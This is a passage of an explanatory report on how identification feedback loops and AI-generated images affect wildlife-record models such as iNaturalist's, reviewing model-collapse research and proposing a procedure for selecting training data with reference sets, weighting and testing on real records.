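The loop is probably strongest when a species disappears from a place where a similar one remains. Suppose a sparrow dies out in a county, but birders continue to report it 20 times a year because they mistake a common sparrow for it. The filter accepts all 20 reports, so a reviewer who checks eBird's data to decide whether the sparrow is still expected will find recent reports and leave the limit unchanged. To avoid this, reviewers could look separately at reports with a photograph or recording that somebody has checked. If the last of those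 is ten years old, they should lower the limit.

iNaturalist's location model has the same weakness, since it also learns from past records. A few wrong Research Grade records could make a species seem expected in a new area, and the platform might then suggest it to more people there. The reverse can happen too, as with the Italian cave salamanders in Germany that iNaturalist reports the model still treats as unexpected. But removing location from the suggestions would be a mistake. Combining it with the image model improves accuracy a great deal, by as much as 20 percent in some groups.

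### How to measure the loop

iNaturalist has already run an experiment that it could adapt to measure the loop. For version 2.11, it trained two models on the same list of species but with different selections of photographs. The results suggested that chance differences between selections change a model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

To test for a feedback loop, iNaturalist could train one model on all eligible records and another only on records where nobody had picked the name from the model's menu. Both should cover the same species and use the same number of photographs of each. Specialists would then name a new set of photographs without seeing any earlier identification, and iNaturalist would compare both models' answers with the specialists'. If the first model repeated familiar mistakes more often than the second, such as calling every worm *L. terrestris*, the loop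 would be at least partly responsible.

The test set should include plenty of earthworms, cicada shells and other groups where people suspect a loop, because an effect averaged across all species could easily be smaller than the 2-point variation between selections. The experiment would probably still underestimate the loop's effect, because some people read the model's suggestion and then type the name themselves, and their records would remain in the second model's training data.

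## Training on generated data

A model that learns from its own wrong suggestions is still learning from real photographs, but a model can also learn from images, sounds or text that another model generated. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, the models gradually become less accurate and their outputs less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

### The shrinking bell curve

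Suppose the wingspans of a butterfly species follow a bell curve with an average of 50 millimetres and a standard deviation of 5. Someone measures 100 butterflies and fits a bell curve to the results. They then throw the measurements away, draw 100 imaginary wingspans from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own average. That average is always a little closer to the sample than the true average is, so the estimate comes out slightly too small. For a sample of *n*:

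expected variance after a round = (1 − 1/*n*) × variance before it

With 100 butterflies, each round loses 1 percent of the variance. After 100 rounds, about 37 percent (0.99^100) is left, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres. The average also drifts, typically by about 4 millimetres, because no real measurements correct it.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Its expected value stays the same only because a few runs with enormous variance offset all the runs in which it shrinks.

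However, this can take many rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives an upper limit on the number. With 100 samples per round and the corrected estimate, about 2,100 rounds are enough to be 95 percent sure that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the sample size.

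Rare categories can disappear much sooner. If one of 100 records shows a rare species, a new draw of 100 has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that has seen no examples of the species can't generate any, so the loss is permanent. Suresh and colleagues showed that a category's chance of surviving *k* rounds is at least 1 − e^(−count/*k*), where count is the number of examples in the original data.

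| Records at the start | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 10% | At least 1% |
| 10 | At least 63% | At least 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | At least 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In a wildlife archive, the first losses would be rare species, unusual plumages of common birds, and places with only a handful of records.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

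Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next copy on those continuations. They measured each copy's perplexity on real text, where a lower score means better predictions. The first copy scored 34. When later copies were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

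In a second set of runs, the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, and performance fell only slightly. But they also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the improvement.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that people who train models usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. In language models trained on simple children's stories, the error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Models of molecule shapes gave a similar result.

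The results were less reassuring for pictures of faces, where adding generated pictures to the real ones slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The model could still draw both men and women, but it seemed to have stopped drawing glasses and other accessories. In a bird archive, two species might differ only in a detail that small.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explained the difference mathematically, using linear regression. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from *d* measurements, and learns from *T* examples whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². In each later round, the latest model generates *T* new outcomes with the same amount of noise. The expected error on real cases after *n* rounds is:

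- If generated data replace the old data: *n* × σ²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1)
- If generated data join the old data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round 10, the new batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

The same set-up also shows what would happen if all the added data were real. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

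| Rounds | Generated data replace the old | Generated data added | Real data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only when the error grows without limit, so by their definition adding generated data does not cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also counts it as collapse when the error is much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. Adding generated data does cause collapse by that definition, because after 100 rounds the error is 163 times what real data would have given. The second, stricter definition seems more useful for a repository, since the purpose of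 collecting new records is to learn something from them.

Even a small share of generated data can limit what a model learns. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a linear model trained on a mixture in which a share *p* of the examples is generated. When there are many more examples than measurements:

error ≈ σ²*d* ÷ *n* + *p*² × *c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *c*² measures how far the generated data differ from reality. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below *p*²*c*². Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1 percent of generated data can cause collapse, by which they mean that extra data eventually stops helping. That's correct, but at 1 percent the lowest possible error is only 0.0001 × *c*², and this limit would probably have no noticeable effect on a model trained on little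 data. At 10 percent, the limit is 100 times higher.

In small language models and image networks trained on mixtures of real and generated data, the generated data slowed the improvement from additional data. However, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on natural text mixed with machine-rephrased text did not make large language models worse. Textbook-style generated text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural. A picture generated from the words "painted bunting" is probably closer to the harmful kind, because it contains nothing from the sighting, whereas a rephrased article keeps most of the information in the original.

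Two theoretical papers from 2026 studied what happens when real data keep arriving. In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026), every round adds a mixture of natural and generated examples that the model can't tell apart. When the task is to estimate an average, the error after *t* rounds falls roughly as 1/*t* if less than half of each new batch is generated, but only as 1/√*t* if three-quarters is. After 100 rounds, the error is about a hundredth of its starting value in the first case and a tenth in the second.

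Amin and colleagues also studied a classifier trained on real examples, some of them labeled by the previous model, much like photographs identified by a machine. With ordinary training, the classifier can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from the model. They proved that other methods can keep improving it whatever that share is, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing those methods need.

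Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, considered a harsher case in which developers discard the old data each time. If the samples are large and equal in size, and a share *a* of each is fresh real data, the error settles at this multiple of the first model's:

1 ÷ [1 − (1 − *a*)²]

The error ends up about 5.3 times its starting level with 10 percent fresh data, and about 1.3 times with 50 percent. If the samples also grow without limit, the error falls towards zero for any steady share of real data. Enough fresh real data can therefore make up for a lot of contamination.

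### Filtering with a verifier

Developers often check generated data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the checker a verifier, which can be a person or a better model. They first trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. A verifier then scored the generator's new pictures for realism, and the researchers trained the generator on the best 10 percent for each digit. They repeated this process 40 times.

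The pictures deteriorated badly without a verifier, but improved quickly and then levelled off with a good one. On a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, the best filtered generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

The generator started with 500 pictures, but the best verifier had trained on all 60,000, and its filtering passed on some of what it had learned. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and with some, quality declined.

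Yi and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that repeated filtering moves the model towards the verifier's estimate. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first and then get worse. Suppose reviewers have never seen a certain bird's juvenile plumage and keep rejecting pictures that show it. A generator trained on the pictures they accept would eventually stop drawing juveniles, and more rounds of the same review wouldn't correct this.

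It also matters which samples are compared with each other. The researchers filtered each digit separately because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. Even then, the verifier rejected too many of the harder variants. Similarly, a wildlife archive that kept the 90 percent of photographs with the best realism scores could lose most of its blurry photographs of nocturnal mammals but hardly any of its photographs of ducks.

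A filter that removes generated pictures from an archive has a further cost, because it also discards real ones. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for the mixture that remains. In terms of the generated share *g*, the detector's miss rate *m* and its false-positive rate *f*, it becomes:

generated share afterwards = *g* × *m* ÷ [*g* × *m* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *f*)]

The best detector in the tests described earlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed 40 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of real photographs. If a tenth of a collection were generated, removing the images it flagged would cut that share to 4.3 percent, which is well worth doing. But if only one image in 10,000 were generated, nearly all the images removed would be real photographs. That loss would hardly matter for common species, but for rare ones it would be better to have a person check the flagged images.

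### Which case a wildlife archive resembles

In most respects, iNaturalist and the Macaulay Library are in the safer situation. They keep their old records, add real ones every day and have reviewers, and the limited evidence suggests that generated images make up a tiny share. They also don't have the closed loop of the bell-curve example, because species-identification models don't generate images and the false pictures mostly come from general-purpose tools such as Gemini. A full loop would need somebody to train an image generator on the archive and users to upload its pictures, repeatedly.

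Even if an archive keeps its older records, a model may not be trained on them. A company that trained only on last year's uploads to save money would lose the protection of the older photographs. iNaturalist avoids this by drawing up to 1,000 photographs per species from its whole collection.

The overall share of generated images can also be misleading. If one image in 10,000 is generated, Dohmatob and colleagues' formula gives a negligible lowest possible error of 0.00000001 × *c*². But a contributor who wants attention will probably choose a rare species. If ten of that species' 100 photographs are generated, applying the formula to that species alone gives 0.01 × *c*², a million times higher. A classifier isn't a linear regression, so the exact ratio means little, but the danger clearly depends on how the generated images are distributed among species.

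Using many different image generators is unlikely to make their mistakes cancel out. In experiments reported in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026), text from several sources did slightly less damage than text from one when all the training data were generated, but the number of sources made no difference when half the data were real. The share of generated data mattered much more.

*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which generator made the data, or has labels. An archive with unlabelled uploads from the public may meet none of these conditions.

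### Experiments with medical images

Nobody seems to have published a test of how generated wildlife photographs affect a species classifier, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained on 5,000 real chest X-rays with classifiers trained on 5,000 generated ones, all tested on 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on generated images did worse on most conditions. The largest drop, for lung lesions, was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

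They also compared training on 1,000 real X-rays with training on the same 1,000 plus 4,000 generated ones. Results improved slightly for some conditions and got worse for others, with no clear pattern. An archive may therefore gain nothing from generated images, even when they do no obvious harm.

Images generated deliberately for training can be more useful. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) found that adding generated pictures of embryos could improve classifiers, even when the real collection was already large. When the researchers replaced real pictures with generated ones, they generated each picture to match the grade of the one it replaced. A developer has no such control over an "improved" photograph uploaded by a contributor, which may show a different species from the one on its label.

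In another experiment by He and colleagues, only the text was generated. A model wrote reports on 9,781 real X-rays, and each new version learned from the previous version's reports. After four rounds, its vocabulary had fallen from 8,186 words to 94. Reports of "no acute findings" when a serious condition was present rose from 13 to 40 percent. The paper's figures for one condition, collapsed lungs, contradict each other, so I would not rely on any single percentage, but the loss of variety is too large to doubt. This was a worst case, with no human-written reports after the first round, but it shows that real images would not protect a model that kept learning from machine-written descriptions of them.

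### A procedure for choosing training data

A repository, or a company that trains on its records, could proceed as follows:

1. Use the provenance flags to exclude generated media, and give less weight to real photographs with heavy editing.
2. Keep a frozen reference set of records whose origin is known, and include it in every round of training.
3. Limit the share of each species' training data that comes from one contributor.
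4. Save the identifier of every record used, along with the model's version number.
5. Test the model on newly collected records that experts have checked.
6. Retrain the model when the repository withdraws enough of the records it learned from.

The case for excluding generated media is strong. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight for low-quality generated data approaches zero when real data are plentiful. In a study by He and colleagues, 4,000 extra X-rays brought no reliable benefit. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, recommend assessing images of unknown quality before adding any of them to the training data.

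There is less evidence about over-edited real photographs. An over-sharpened photograph of a beetle may still be useful for training if the species has few other pictures. eBird keeps photographs tagged "Over-edited" public, and its media policy doesn't specify whether Merlin trains on them. A developer could find out whether such photographs help their own model by training it with and without them.

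Suppose a beetle has 400 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| No known problem | 270 | 1 | 270 |
| Over-edited | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Generated, or altered beyond recognition | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of 0.2 is a guess that the developer should test. Most of the 270 photographs will have no provenance information, but excluding them would waste too much good data.

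The reference set should consist mainly of photographs for which the repository has seen the camera's original file. It can also include photographs uploaded before 2022, because convincing image generators weren't widely available then, although editing software could already add false detail. Experts should check the names too, since an old photograph can easily have the wrong one.

Several results support keeping such a set. Besides Shumailov and colleagues' runs with 10 percent real text, He and colleagues trained a language model on X-ray reports for four rounds with different shares of real reports. They measured perplexity on real ones:

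| Real reports in each round | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The first figure had a standard deviation of 209, but the difference is still large. He et al. suggest that at least 50 to 75 percent real data may be necessary. Measured by perplexity, 25 percent already gave most of the benefit, but variety recovered much less. At that level, the generated reports used only 43 different words, or 93 when the researchers also filtered the data for quality. An archive meant to preserve rare cases should aim for a higher share of real data than perplexity alone would suggest.

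Amin and colleagues' work also supports giving the reference set extra weight, but only if nearly all the later data are generated. When most new records are real, too much weight on old photographs would make the model worse at recognising newly arrived species. The repository should therefore add a new reference set every year or so and leave the earlier ones unchanged.

None of these studies tested a limit on each contributor's share, so the third step is based mainly on common sense. If one person took 40 of a species' 100 photographs and ran them all through the same "enhance" tool, the model could learn the tool's false wing pattern as a feature of the species. Limiting that person to 10 percent of the total would leave six of their photographs and 60 by other people, which is below iNaturalist's minimum of 100. Datasets for rare species also often depend on one devoted photographer.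 It would be better to give the 40 photographs less weight in training, and to lift the limit if the photographer supplies the originals.

The evidence for testing on new, real records is much better. In He and colleagues' experiment with no real reports, the final model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output and 211.5 on real reports. A developer who tested it only on generated reports would have thought it nearly perfect. Developers of a species-identification model could be misled in the same way if the same tool had altered both their training and test photographs. The test photographs should therefore come from photographers whose pictures aren't in the training data, and experts should identify the species without seeing the model's answer.

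The developer should also report results for rare species and unusual plumages separately, because those results are the most likely to get worse. With 200 test photographs in a group and an accuracy of about 90 percent, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline but not a small one.

None of the studies measured what happens when developers remove bad records and retrain, but Dohmatob and colleagues' formula suggests that it should help. In that formula, the lowest possible error grows with the square of the generated share, so removing half of the generated records would cut that error by about three-quarters. How soon to retrain depends on the species. If one of a spider species' 1,000 photographs was altered, the developer can wait for the next scheduled update. If the repository withdraws ten of a species' 100 photographs,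 the developer should retrain promptly, or stop the app from suggesting that species until the new model is ready.
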